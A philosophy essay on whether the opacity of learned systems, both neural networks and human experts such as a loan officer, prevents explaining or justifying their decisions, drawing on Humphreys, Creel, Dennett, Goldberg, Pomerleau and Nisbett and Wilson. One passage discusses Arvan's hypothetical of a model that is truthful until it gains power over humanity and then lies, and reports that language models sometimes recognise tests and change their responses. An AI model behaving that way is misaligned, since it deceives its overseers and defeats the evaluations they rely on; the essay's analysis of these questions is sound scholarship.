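# Whether a Learned System's Opacity Prevents Us from Explaining or Justifying Its Decisions

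## Learned systems, opacity, and what one can ask about a decision

A learned system is a person, animal or program that acquired its way of deciding from examples or feedback, without anyone writing it down as rules. A child who can tell dogs from cats is a learned system, and so is a doctor with thirty years of experience reading X-rays. Among programs, the best known are artificial neural networks ("networks" below). A network computes its output using a large set of numbers called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs are mostly right, and the network is then used on new cases. Both people and networks often make good decisions, but nobody can follow the whole process behind a decision, including, in the case of people, the person who made it.

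Philosophers call this condition opacity. They first discussed it at length in the 2000s, when writing about computer simulations, and the discussion spread to machine learning as hospitals, courts and banks began using learned systems. Few of them doubt that many learned systems are opaque, but they disagree about whether anyone can still explain an opaque system's decision, rely on it, or justify it to the person it affects.

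### One loan, decided twice

A tiler asks a bank for a loan to buy a van. Her income is steady, but her debts are high. The bank gives her file to a loan officer who has read thousands of files and seen how the loans turned out. Nobody taught him a formula. He reads her file for ten minutes and refuses the loan. If she asks him why, he will probably mention the debts, and he may be right, though there is good evidence that people often misreport their reasons.

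Suppose the bank gives the same file to a network it trained on its past loans. The network's output falls below a cut-off, and the bank refuses the loan.

A network consists of many small units called artificial neurons, and a single one is simple enough to read completely. Take a neuron with two inputs, steady income and low debt, each of which is 1 if the applicant has it and 0 if she doesn't. The neuron multiplies steady income by 0.8 and low debt by 0.9, adds the results, and approves the loan if the sum exceeds 1.3. There are only four possible applicants:

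| Steady income | Low debt | Sum | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0.9 | refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 1.7 | approve |

The neuron approves only when both factors hold. The tiler is in the second row. Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* uses the same sort of device, the "perceptron" of 1958, as an example of a network that people can understand. Depending on its settings, the perceptron works as a logical AND or OR. The neuron here is an AND, but lowering its threshold from 1.3 to 0.5 while keeping the same two weights would make it an OR, which approves anyone with at least one of the factors.

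This rule isn't apparent from the weights alone, and finding it took going through every possible case. Debt counts no more than income at this bank, even though its weight is 0.9 and income's is 0.8, since swapping the two weights would leave all four decisions the same.

That step fails in a large network. Each further yes-or-no factor doubles the number of cases, so thirty factors give more than a billion rows. Most neurons in a large network also take their inputs from other neurons, and nobody has labelled those inputs "steady income" or "low debt". A weight deep inside the network may multiply a quantity the bank has no word for, and its effect on the decision depends on thousands of other weights. Each multiplication is easy, but the largest networks have many billions of weights, and a person doing one multiplication a second would need almost 32 years for a single billion.

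A computer can do the multiplications and print every intermediate value. Creel grants this but points out that someone with the input and the weights could trace every neuron's response, arrive at the right output, and still not know why the network classified the case correctly or how much each neuron contributed. The printout would not give her what the four-row table does.

### Opaque to whom, and when

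Discussions of opacity usually start from Humphreys's definition in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). A process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the elements that matter for judging its result.

On this definition, opacity is a relation between a process and a person. The two-weight neuron is opaque to the tiler on Monday, when the bank has told her nothing, and transparent to her on Tuesday, after a clerk has shown her the weights and the threshold, though the neuron itself hasn't changed. Greif observes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that writers on AI sometimes use the word for a property of the system and sometimes for the situation of the people who deal with it, and switching between the two senses causes a fair amount of confusion.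 Because the definition includes the word "all", ignorance of one relevant element is enough to make a process opaque, even to someone who knows a great deal about it.

Humphreys also has a stronger notion, on which a process is *essentially* opaque to a person if that person's nature makes it impossible to know all its relevant elements. He had in mind computations so fast and complex that no human, or group of humans, could in practice reproduce or understand them. Creel thinks the obstacle is length rather than speed, since checking a big program line by line may take longer than a lifetime. Even a trivial calculation runs too fast to watch, but one can read the record of it afterwards.

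Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, take "impossible" in the definition of opacity to mean beyond what people can do with finite time, space and minds. They choose this common-sense reading because a purely logical one would make the notion useless, since there is no logical contradiction in a human checking every step of a vast computation.

The word "relevant" is the weak point in Humphreys's definition, and *Opacity thought through* (Beisbart 2021) presents the problem as a dilemma. If we divide the process into large pieces, such as the whole calculation of a score, the pieces are clearly relevant, but they are few enough for people to know. If we divide it into single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that every addition is relevant. Beisbart proposes treating opacity as a matter of degree, so that a method is opaque to the extent that people find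 it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

One can keep Humphreys's definition and partly answer the objection by defining relevance as relevance to judging the result. Relevance then doesn't depend on what a person happens to care about, so a customer's indifference cannot make the bank's process transparent to her, an absurdity Beisbart warns against. People will still disagree about what is relevant, since an engineer looking for faults and a lawyer looking for discrimination would list different things.

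### Four hard cases

Several authors have distinguished kinds of opacity, and their lists are easy to confuse because they use different criteria. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) reviews the main lists. Burrell (2016) sorts opacity by its source: corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and scale and complexity. Creel sorts it by what a person would know if the opacity were gone. Boge (2022) separates opacity about *how* a network learns from opacity about *what* it has learned.

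**A secret but simple formula.** Suppose that the bank uses the two-weight neuron and keeps it in a safe. The tiler cannot know why she was refused, because the formula is secret. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, calls this "shallow" opacity. The bank tells the customer that the system has decided, although it could find out the reasons if it wanted to. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, seems to be a real example. Doboszewski and Elder, following an earlier analysis by Rudin, class it as a black box because it is proprietary, although its documentation indicates that it is not too complex to follow. Disclosure would remove most or all of this kind of opacity. If the bank published its neuron as computer code, technical illiteracy would still prevent a customer who cannot read code from understanding it, but a friend who programs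 could explain it to her in five minutes.

**An encrypted program.** Next the bank posts its program on the internet in encrypted form. Anyone can have a copy, but nobody outside the bank can read it, so possessing all the information is different from knowing it. Then the bank loses the key. The program is now opaque to everyone, including the bank, perhaps permanently. It is still a poor example of essential opacity, because people lack the key rather than the mental capacity to understand the program. It may consist of only two weights and a threshold, which any adult could grasp. A process can therefore be unknown to everyone without being complex.

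Creel distinguishes functional transparency (knowing the program's algorithm, meaning the high-level rules that lead from input to output), structural transparency (knowing how the code carries out that algorithm) and run transparency (knowing what happened on a particular run, with that hardware and that data). Having one does not guarantee having another. If the bank truthfully announces that its encrypted program approves only people with steady income and low debt, the public has functional transparency but no structural transparency. If a clerk typed another customer's debts into the tiler's file, somebody has to examine the run to find the error, because it appears in neither the rule nor the code. Creel's own examples of problems with runs are cosmic rays that flip bits in the computers of balloon-borne telescopes, and reoffending scores based on arrest records in a country where the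 chance of arrest for the same crime differs by race.

Of the sources of opacity on Burrell's list, only scale and complexity apply to the loan officer's brain, as with a large network. Nobody is keeping his brain secret, and no available training would enable anyone to read his decision off it. The brain is harder to study than the network in one respect, because nobody can record everything that happened in it during those ten minutes or run it again on the same file with one figure changed and all else equal, if only because he would remember the first time. He can talk about his decision, though it is unclear how useful his account would be.

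**A network with published weights.** Anyone can download the whole system, and a trained engineer can read the code and replay the tiler's case exactly as it ran, so neither secrecy nor technical illiteracy makes the system opaque to her. She has run transparency and, in a thin sense, structural transparency. She lacks functional transparency because she cannot say which rule the weights implement. Creel notes that a machine-learning system contains at least two algorithms, the one that guides the learning and the one the learning produces, and engineers usually know only the first well.

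Boge distinguishes how a network learned from what it learned. One can know a good deal about one and little about the other. An engineer with a complete log of the training could look up how every old loan shifted every weight, yet she might still not know that the network now gives lower scores to people who apply after midnight. An auditor who sends in test applications at different hours could discover that pattern without knowing how the training produced it. Similarly, we can see from the table what the toy neuron computes, but not where 0.8 and 0.9 came from.

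Müller adds an extreme case, which he calls "deep" opacity, where even experts could not possibly find out what the system might do. It is hard to establish whether a given network is deeply opaque, because experts who have failed to understand it so far might still succeed later.

### A definition that gives away part of the answer

Durán and Formanek tried to make Humphreys's wording more exact by replacing his terms one at a time. They reason that a process with epistemically relevant elements can be understood as a justification, an argument with premises, steps and a conclusion, and not just as a chain of causes. The relevant elements must therefore be the steps of that justification. Knowing the steps means having access to them and being able to survey them, which is to check them all in a finite time that suits the person checking. A process is opaque to someone who can't do this.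 Their formula, read literally, requires that the person lack both abilities, but in their discussion they treat lacking either one as enough. They have to, because otherwise a network with published weights would count as transparent. Their example of a process that isn't opaque is a program that prints "hello world", written in machine code by someone who knows the processor's circuits and can justify every step of the program's execution.

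This definition works fairly well for simulations, because a simulation derives later states of a model from earlier ones, and we can ask whether each derivation is valid. For decisions like the bank's, it settles too much in advance. If "opaque" *means* that a person cannot survey the steps of the justification, then we can conclude from the definition alone, without examining any network or brain, that she cannot justify an opaque decision by going through its steps.

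The definition leaves open whether the decision can be justified in some other way. Durán and Formanek believe it can. They reject the sceptical conclusion that, because most computational processes in science are essentially opaque to humans, we are not justified in believing the results. Their argument uses a form of reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually yields true beliefs. In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán later described the choice as one between justification from inside the algorithm and from outside it.

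Treating the process as a justification raises a further difficulty. Beisbart, writing about simulations, separates the question of whether the computer worked out the consequences of the model correctly from the question of whether the model fits the world. The same distinction applies to the bank. Even if an auditor confirmed every multiplication in the network, she would have shown only that the refusal follows from the weights, not that the weights help predict who repays or that it is fair to refuse someone on that basis. Quite possibly she still wouldn't understand why this file led to a refusal. Beisbart finds the definition too narrow on similar grounds, since being unable to check a computation by hand is only one kind of opacity.

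It seems better, then, to leave justification out of the definition and call a process opaque to a person who does not know all the elements that matter for judging its result. This definition isn't perfectly neutral either, since it mentions judging, but it leaves open how many of those elements a person must know to justify a decision.

### What the applicant may be asking for

When the tiler asks "why?", she may want several different things, and opacity need not affect them all equally.

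She may want to *predict* whether the bank would refuse her again next month, or refuse her brother. A broker who has sent the bank five hundred files may be good at guessing this without knowing anything about how the system works inside. His guesses depend on the bank behaving regularly and on his having seen enough examples.

The tiler may want to find the *causes* of the refusal. A cause of a decision, as the term is used here, is a factor whose change would have changed the decision, whether or not anyone is aware of it. The two-weight neuron gave her a score of 0.8. With low debt she would have scored 1.7 and been approved, so her debts were a cause. Another applicant has neither steady income nor low debt and scores 0. Paying off his debts would raise his score to 0.9 and a steady job would raise it to 0.8, but the neuron would refuse him either way. Only the two factors together are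 a cause of his refusal. So an applicant who asks which factor caused a refusal may have no simple answer, even when the system is completely transparent.

She may want the bank to *justify* the refusal. Müller holds that this is mainly what people want when a bank turns them down, since they ask for reasons and a causal story alone doesn't satisfy them. Philosophers distinguish two senses of "reason". A motivating reason is the consideration that moved an agent to decide as it did, as when the officer refuses the tiler because he thinks tilers are unreliable. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of a decision, whether or not it moved anyone. Her heavy debts, for example, count in favour of a refusal even if the officer never looked at them.

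Transparency is not enough to justify a decision, because full knowledge of a process does not supply normative reasons. Anyone can read the two-weight neuron from end to end and still not know whether 1.3 is a sensible threshold, or whether a bank ought to turn away a fruit picker with low debts because her income comes in summer. Answering those questions requires facts about repayment and some view of what is fair. Whether justification requires transparency at all is a separate and harder question.

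Finally, she may want somebody to *answer* for the decision. A party is answerable if it can rightly be asked to give reasons and respond to criticism. This is separate from whether anyone knows how the decision was made. The bank may be answerable for a refusal that nobody there can explain, while the neuron, though completely transparent, can't answer for anything. Müller accordingly doesn't expect an AI system to explain its own reasoning. He thinks that people at present want the humans who use the system to be able to explain the decisions they base on it.

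### The simple argument from opacity

Much of the worry about opaque systems rests on a short piece of reasoning:

1. Nobody knows the process by which a learned system reaches its decision.
2. Explaining or justifying a decision requires knowing the process that produced it.
3. So nobody can explain or justify a learned system's decision.

The conclusion follows if "knowing the process" means the same thing in both premises, which is not obvious. Opacity means that nobody knows *all* the relevant elements of the process. The second premise is easiest to believe when read as requiring only *some* knowledge of it. If the bank could establish that the tiler's debts made the difference, it would seem to have explained the refusal to her for most purposes, even with billions of weights unexamined. With "all" in the first premise and "some" in the second, the argument is invalid. A defender has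 to show either that a proper explanation or justification requires knowing every relevant element, or that with large networks people lack even the knowledge they need. The first is a claim about what explaining and justifying involve, while the second is largely a matter of evidence, which may differ from one system to another.

The second premise also assumes that explaining a decision and justifying it require the same thing. A causal explanation has to describe the process that produced the decision, but a justification might rest on the applicant's finances and the bank's record with similar loans, and hardly mention that process. Humphreys himself compares computations with scientific instruments, and recalls a long-standing dispute over whether users of an instrument must know what happens between input and output to know that it shows something real. If they do not need to know this,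 the second premise is false for at least some beliefs, though a refused applicant is owed something other than a correct reading.

The argument isn't specific to computers. If it is sound, it also applies to the loan officer, since nobody can follow the process in his brain. It would then follow that even an experienced officer has never justified a refusal, which would surprise most people.

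## Predicting and guessing at a system from the outside

The broker's success at guessing the bank's decisions suggests that opacity doesn't rule out prediction altogether. But predictions like his rest on assumptions about the system, and they tend to fail when those assumptions are wrong.

### Three stances

In the early 1970s the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting a system, which he called stances. His main example was a computer that plays chess.

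Taking the *physical stance* means predicting what a system will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. This works very well for a rock sliding down a slope, an example given in *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a forum post about Dennett's idea. For a chess computer it is possible in principle, but the task would be "prodigious", according to *The Intentional Stance*, course notes from Lancaster University. For the loan officer's brain it is hopeless. The physical stance is still useful when something breaks or has no power, since anyone can predict that an unplugged chess computer won't make a move.

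Taking the *design stance* means predicting what a system will do from how it is supposed to work, ignoring its physics. Someone who has set an alarm clock for seven can expect it to ring then without opening the case, and a programmer who knows the chess program can work out its reply to any move. These predictions go wrong if the system is broken or the predictor has misunderstood its design. Learned systems are harder to predict this way because the bank's engineers designed only the training procedure and its target. From these they can predict that the network will mostly refuse people who resemble past defaulters, but not what it will do with the tiler's file.

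Taking the *intentional stance* means treating the system as an agent with beliefs and desires, and asking what such an agent would rationally do. A strong chess program is too complicated for even its programmers to follow move by move, so an opponent does best to assume that it "wants" to win and to look for its best move. This requires no assumptions about what is inside the machine. The method fails when the system does something irrational, through a blunder or a quirk. The tiler will correctly predict her refusal if she reasons that the bank wants its money back and that it believes people with heavy debts often default, but the same reasoning would never lead her to expect lower scores for people who apply after midnight.

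*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, a recent philosophy paper, describes research that attributes beliefs and desires to language models in order to predict and steer them. Some philosophers use the intentional stance to defend holding machines and people to the same standard.

With a network, we can also predict the decision by running a copy of the network on the tiler's file. If the program involves no randomness, this prediction will be perfect, but it may not explain the decision.

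### Knowing who will win

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, has pointed out that we can be confident about the result of a chess game without being able to predict the moves. We expect the world champion to beat an amateur, but we can't say what moves she will play, because anyone who could reliably predict them could play them too and would be just as strong. Our confidence comes from knowing her goal and how good she is at achieving it. It would be misplaced if she had decided to lose, or if they were playing a game that was new to her.

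The Elo rating system, which chess federations use, predicts players' scores from past results alone. A player rated 400 points above her opponent should score about 91% of the points on average, counting a draw as half a point.

The bank's owners can reason the same way. If borrowers repaid most of the loans the network approved in the past, they will probably repay most of those it approves next year, whoever the borrowers are. This doesn't help the tiler, who wants to know about a single decision.

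### Replacing the clinician with a formula

In the 1960s psychologists found that they could predict many experts' judgments with a simple weighted sum. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) asked whether such a formula might do the expert's job better than the expert.

The task was to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones using the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire that gives each patient a profile of eleven scores. The psychologist Paul Meehl had collected the profiles of 861 patients clearly diagnosed as one or the other, and 29 clinical psychologists had rated every profile on a scale from least to most psychotic. Meehl had chosen this task because psychologists believed the diagnosis depended on the pattern of the scores, so adding them up should work badly.

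For each clinician, Goldberg used regression to find the eleven weights that brought the weighted sum closest to that clinician's ratings. He didn't use the real diagnoses in this step, so the formula could only imitate the clinician. He then compared both the ratings and the formula's scores with the diagnoses, measuring accuracy as a correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

| | Clinicians | Fitted formulas |
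|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Average of all 29 ratings | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Typical individual | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Least accurate | 0.14 | 0.16 |

Of the 29 formulas, 25 were more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Goldberg had fitted and tested them on the same patients, which could explain part of their advantage. But when he fitted the formulas to half of the profiles and tested them on the other half, they were still more accurate in 86% of the comparisons. When he fitted them to only a tenth of the profiles, they were more accurate in 72%.

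The differences are small, and neither the clinicians nor the formula did very well. In one of the seven groups of patients, the typical clinician clearly beat the formula, and Goldberg warned against generalising too far from one study. But it is surprising that a formula made to imitate a clinician should beat the clinician at all.

Goldberg's explanation is that people are inconsistent. A tired or distracted clinician may give the same profile different ratings on different days, and this random variation can only make the ratings less accurate. The formula always gives the same profile the same score. An equation from earlier research on judgment separates the two effects:

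accuracy of the clinician = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Rₑ, the correlation between the diagnoses and the best weighted sum of the eleven scores, was 0.46. G, the correlation between that sum and the clinician's own formula, averaged 0.68. Rₛ, the correlation between that formula and the clinician's actual ratings, averaged 0.77. C, the correlation between the parts of the diagnoses and of the ratings that the weighted sums miss, averaged 0.08.

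The formula's accuracy is G × Rₑ, which is 0.31. The clinician keeps only 0.77 of that, about 0.24, because they don't stick to the formula, and gains about 0.05 from noticing things that a weighted sum can't express. The total is 0.29, which differs from the 0.28 in the table only because the inputs are rounded averages. So the clinicians had some insight that the formulas lacked, but it added less accuracy than they lost by departing from the formulas. This explanation fits the averaged ratings, where the formula no longer helped, because averaging 29 people cancels most of their random variation.

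The figure of 0.77 matters more to the question of opacity than the contest does. With eleven weights, Goldberg could predict a clinician's ratings fairly well without knowing anything about the clinician's thinking.

### What the formula shows about the clinician

A model can reproduce a clinician's judgments without reproducing the process behind them. Goldberg borrowed the term "paramorphic" for such models. He thought their weights were commonly, and probably "somewhat inappropriate[ly]", read as a description of how the clinician thinks.

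Two loan officers can use different methods and still make the same decision on every possible file. One gives half a point for steady income and half a point for low debt, and approves anyone with a full point. The other refuses at once if income is irregular, and looks at the debts only if income is steady. Any formula that fits one officer's decisions fits the other's equally well, even though only the first officer adds anything up and the second often doesn't look at the debts.

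A weighted sum can also do well when the correct rule is not a weighted sum. Goldberg describes an experiment by Yntema and Torgerson in which people learned to judge objects by size, shape and colour, using a rule that depended on combinations of the three. After training, one participant's judgments had a correlation of 0.84 with the correct answers, while a weighted sum built to imitate those judgments reached 0.89.

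The weights may even mislead us about which inputs matter. Suppose neat handwriting sways the loan officer, and the neat writers in his files happen to have low debts. A formula that uses only income and debts will give debts a large weight and predict his decisions well, even though he ignores debts. The formula will stop working when applicants start typing their forms.

### Guesses that someone can test

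To find out whether the debts or the handwriting influenced the officer's decision, the bank has to change one and keep the other the same. It could give him a neatly written file with heavy debts and see what he decides.

A good guess about a cause, in this sense, predicts what would happen if someone changed the input in a particular way. "The bank has something against tradespeople" is too vague to count. "The bank would have approved this same file with 'teacher' in place of 'tiler'" is a good guess even if it is false, because someone can test it by submitting the altered file. The guesser doesn't need to know anything about the inside of the system. Such a test can show which inputs cause a decision, but not how the system gets from those inputs to the decision. It therefore can't distinguish the officer who adds points from the one who checks income first, since the same inputs cause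 both officers' decisions.

This kind of testing works better on networks than on people, because one trial doesn't affect the next if the weights stay fixed. To test its officers, the bank would have to spread altered files across several of them and compare averages. It might then learn how they generally treat tilers, but not whether her trade changed the decision in her case.

### The network that steered by the grass

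*Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (Pomerleau, 1992) describes one such guess, which began with a near-accident and led to a repair. As a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, Pomerleau built ALVINN, a system of small networks that steered a vehicle using camera images. Each network learned to match a human driver's steering. The highway network had only four hidden units, the neurons between the input and the output.

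After training on two miles of a four-lane highway, this network drove by itself for about four miles. It swerved slightly when some vehicles passed. Then it came to a bridge and swerved so sharply that the safety driver had to take over.

Pomerleau hypothesized that the network had been steering by the grass. Along the training road, the grass on the left appeared as a dark triangle in the upper left corner of the image. The further left the vehicle was, the larger the triangle, so its size was a good guide to how far to turn right. On the bridge, a concrete barrier took the place of the grass.

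If he was right, anything else that hid the grass should disrupt the steering too. On 32 test images with a guardrail along the left side of the road, the network's average steering error was more than twice its average for the whole set of 180. Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*, for which Pomerleau recalled the episode in 2016, credited the discovery to extensive tests of how the network responded to different images. His thesis shows that he also diagrammed the network's weights. He found large ones on the connections from the upper corners of the image, where grass and passing cars appear, while the network largely ignored the centre and the bottom.

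The guardrail images were not conclusive, because a guardrail hides the grass but also adds a bright shape to the picture, and either change might have caused the failure. Retraining offered a further test. If the network relied on the grass because it had been a reliable guide in training, then retraining on images where the grass was unreliable should fix the problem.

Pomerleau first added random noise to every point of the training images, a common way to stop a network from relying on accidents of its training data. This made matters worse, because the noise obscured the thin lane markings but left the big patch of grass visible, so the network had little else to steer by. He then altered whole patches of the image, mostly near the upper corners. Sometimes he changed the brightness of the grass, and sometimes he added a shape that might have been a passing car. The retrained network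 had small weights from the corners, and it steered about as well with guardrails as without them. It crossed the bridge where the earlier network had failed and drove 21.2 miles before failing when the width of the road changed.

### Many rules fit the same record

One objection is that we can never determine from past behaviour which rule a system follows, because many rules fit it. The philosopher Marcus Arvan raises this objection about language models in a 2025 Scientific American opinion article, *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*. In his example, a model might have learned either to tell people the truth, or to tell them the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026 and then to lie. All the evidence before that date fits both, so no earlier test could distinguish them. The date has now passed, but the same argument works with any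 later date. Arvan concludes that we can never know whether a model has learned the wrong goals until it misbehaves.

Arvan's point about evidence is correct, but it applies to everything we learn from experience. Nelson Goodman made the same point in the 1950s with emeralds. All the emeralds examined so far are green, but they also fit the rule "green if examined before a certain future date, and otherwise blue". Similarly, the loan officer's record fits both "refuse people with heavy debts" and "refuse them until next Friday, then approve everyone", though nobody at the bank takes the second rule seriously. If the objection showed that we cannot predict networks, it would also show that we cannot predict the officer. Arvan thinks that we can get adequate behaviour from AI only in the way we get it from people, through policing, military force and social practices that reward some conduct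 and deter the rest.

The reply leaves a practical problem, though. We expect the officer to be the same on Friday partly because we have known many people built much as he is, and they rarely change their habits on a set date. We have less experience with any new kind of network. Some of the rival rules are also ordinary. "Steer by the lane markings" and "steer by the grass" both worked on Pomerleau's two miles of training road, and training produced a network that relied on the grass. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that two networks can do equally well on their training data but compute their outputs in essentially different ways, and so behave differently on new cases. It concludes that standard testing cannot give enough assurance that a widely used general system is safe.

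Arvan extends his objection to research on the inside of models, arguing that any evidence will come from a tiny fraction of the situations a model could face. This seems wrong for a network whose weights no longer change. Its past outputs fit many rules, but its weights and code determine its output for every input, including those nobody has tried. The table for the two-weight neuron covered every possible applicant, and the neuron could not have had a hidden rule about Fridays, because the date was not one of its inputs. A large network has too many possible inputs for such a table. This is a serious difficulty, but it comes from the network's size and not from the logic of induction.

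A system that behaves differently when tested is a harder case, because the tests are a misleading sample of its behaviour. Arvan says that language models sometimes recognise tests and change their responses. A bank has the same problem when an officer knows which files the auditor will read. The bank can mix those files in with the others, which works as long as the officer cannot tell them apart.

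### Inputs nobody has tried

Prediction from past behaviour works best on cases that resemble past ones, but it is often hard to tell which cases do. Pomerleau found that a network he had trained on a paved path in sunshine could also drive there in cloud or rain, but not in snow. Someone who knew only its record might have expected it to handle snow too.

Someone who knew how the system prepared its images would have expected trouble from the design stance alone, without reading the weights. The system converted colour to brightness by making bluer points brighter. The bare path was bluer than its surroundings and so came out brighter, and the network learned to follow a bright road. With snow on the ground, the path came out darker than its surroundings.

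A diagram of the network's weights drawn before the drive would have shown the large weights from the upper corners, and a person who knew that bridges have no grass beside the road could have predicted a problem at the bridge. More practice on ordinary highway would probably not have revealed it. Pomerleau doubted that even much longer training would have fixed it, since grass is a good guide almost everywhere and mistakes at rare bridges add little to a network's average error.

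Knowing how a system works inside is most useful in situations like this, where two features appear together in every case tested so far but not in a new one. An outsider who already suspected that the grass mattered could have checked by altering images. But there are endless things to alter, and examining the weights gave an idea of where to start.

It is less clear how much this would help with a large network. Even with four hidden units, Pomerleau found some weights that did not fit his interpretation, and he thought that reading such diagrams by eye could give only a rough explanation. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that much of a modern model's complexity handles cases that no simple rule covers. If so, a simple account of its internals would be least reliable for unusual inputs, where the risks often are.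 The bridge is a partial counterexample, since "large weights from the corners" is a very simple account and applies directly to a rare case. However, Pomerleau was explaining a failure that had already happened, while someone inspecting a network before any failure has to decide which of its many oddities to worry about.

Nobody can draw such a diagram for the loan officer, but the bank can vary the files it gives him and ask him what he bases his decisions on.

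## How accurately people report why they decided

The bank can ask the loan officer why he refused the tiler, and he will almost certainly have an answer. Psychologists call such an answer a self-report. An experimenter who arranged the influences on a decision can check self-reports by comparing what influenced people with what they say influenced them. Such experiments have found large errors, but the size of the errors depends a good deal on what the experimenter asks about and when.

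### Learning more than one can say

In *Implicit Learning of Artificial Grammars* (1967), the psychologist Arthur Reber had students memorise short strings of letters that looked random but followed an artificial grammar, a set of rules about which letters may follow which. He then told the students that there were rules, without saying what they were, and asked them to pick out the new strings that obeyed them. They got about 79% right, where guessing would have given 50%, but they couldn't state the rules. Reber concluded that they had absorbed the grammar without being aware of it. The loan officer learned in much the same way, from cases without a formula.

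The students might instead have learned which letters occur side by side. Suppose a smaller grammar in which every string starts with T, continues with any number of Ps, then has a V, and either ends there or adds XS. TV, TPPV and TPVXS are grammatical, but TPXS and PPV are not. Someone who has noticed only which letters occur side by side will reject TPXS because she has never seen an X straight after a P. She will wrongly accept PPV because she has seen both of its pairs, PP and PV, but she will still do much better than chance.

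Later experiments suggest that Reber's students had learned many fragments like these. In *A Case of Syntactical Learning and Judgment*, Dulany, Carlson and Dewey (1984) asked people to mark the letters that made each string right or wrong, and the fragments they marked were enough to explain their accuracy. In *Synthetic Grammar Learning*, Perruchet and Pacteau (1990) showed some people only the pairs of letters, and they judged whole strings nearly as well as people who had studied whole strings. So the students may have failed to state Reber's rules partly because they were not using them.

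A fairer test is whether a report contains everything the person used to decide. In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) describe an experiment from the 1970s in which people learned a concept, wrote down their rule for it, and sorted a set of examples. A week later they sorted the examples again using only their written rules, and strangers to the experiment did the same with the learners' rules. The learners' second attempts agreed more closely with the strangers' than with their own first attempts, so the learners had evidently known something they hadn't written down. The difference was small, though, since all the sorts agreed fairly well.

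The psychologist Karl Duncker, who studied problem solving in the 1930s, thought, roughly, that a person's account of their thinking is fairly reliable about what it includes but not about what it leaves out. If he was right, the tiler could still rely on what the officer does tell her. In the 1970s, two psychologists at the University of Michigan argued that what people include is often wrong too.

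### The pill and the stockings

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed many experiments and added several of their own. In one of the earlier experiments, which Nisbett ran with Stanley Schachter in the 1960s, people took a series of increasingly strong electric shocks. Some had first swallowed a placebo that they were told would cause palpitations, trembling hands and butterflies in the stomach, which are also symptoms of being shocked. The experimenters expected these people to blame the pill for their symptoms and so tolerate stronger shocks. They tolerated four times the amperage that the others did.

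An experimenter then asked each of them why they had taken so much shock. A typical subject said he didn't really know, then suggested that he might have got used to shocks from building radios at 13 or 14. Only 3 of the 12 people in the pill group said they had put their symptoms down to the pill. When the experimenter explained the theory, subjects typically found it interesting and thought that many people might react that way, but that they themselves hadn't.

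Building radios might partly explain why that one man could tolerate strong shocks. It can't explain why the people who expected symptoms from the pill took four times as much shock as those who didn't, unless far more people in the first group happened to have built radios.

In another experiment, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by at a shop which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it might have mattered when the interviewer asked. A version with 378 people and four different nightgowns also showed a preference for the right. The researchers found the effect by accident while trying, unsuccessfully, to influence people's choices with the smell of the clothes.

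People also made the opposite mistake, reporting influences that apparently had no effect. Some students watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the corridor outside. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, but 55% of them said it had lowered at least one rating.

In the stockings experiment, someone who says she chose the right-hand pair for its knit seems to be confabulating, which means giving a sincere but false account of her own reasons. But looking at a pair last may have made its knit seem finer, and she may have chosen it because it seemed finer. In that case her report of her motivating reason is correct, but she missed an earlier cause that made the reason seem true. The same could hold for the officer, if bad handwriting makes an applicant's debts look worse to him. He would be right that the debts influenced his decision, but the tiler would still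 want to know about the handwriting.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that in many of the studies the hidden influence may have mattered less than the reasons people gave. They also acknowledged choosing situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so we can't infer from their results how often people are wrong in ordinary life. This bias may not have been strong, because the researchers were no better than their subjects at predicting what would have an effect.

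### Why the observers matter

How often people report their reasons correctly doesn't show whether they have any special knowledge of their own minds. They could have it and still make mistakes, as they do about things they can see, or lack it and still guess well. For example, a loan officer can say that debts count against an applicant without looking into his own mind, since anyone familiar with banks could say the same.

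Nisbett and Wilson compared people's reports with the guesses of outside observers to test whether people have *privileged access*, meaning knowledge of their own states or causes that an equally well-informed outsider lacks. If they do, their reports should be more accurate than an outsider's guesses. But if an outsider does just as well from a short description of the situation, people could have produced their reports without privileged access.

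Nisbett and Nancy Bellows gave women a long file on an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. They varied whether the file described her as attractive, as having excellent academic credentials, as having spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, and as having been in a car accident. They also varied whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated her on four qualities and then said how much each of the five factors had influenced each rating. Observers who had never seen a file answered similar questions, such as how much a woman's good looks would affect how much they liked her.

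| Rating | Readers' reports and actual effects | Readers' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The readers were very accurate about what had influenced their ratings of intelligence, but so were the observers, whose guesses had a correlation of 0.98 with the actual effects. Neither group was very accurate about the other three ratings.

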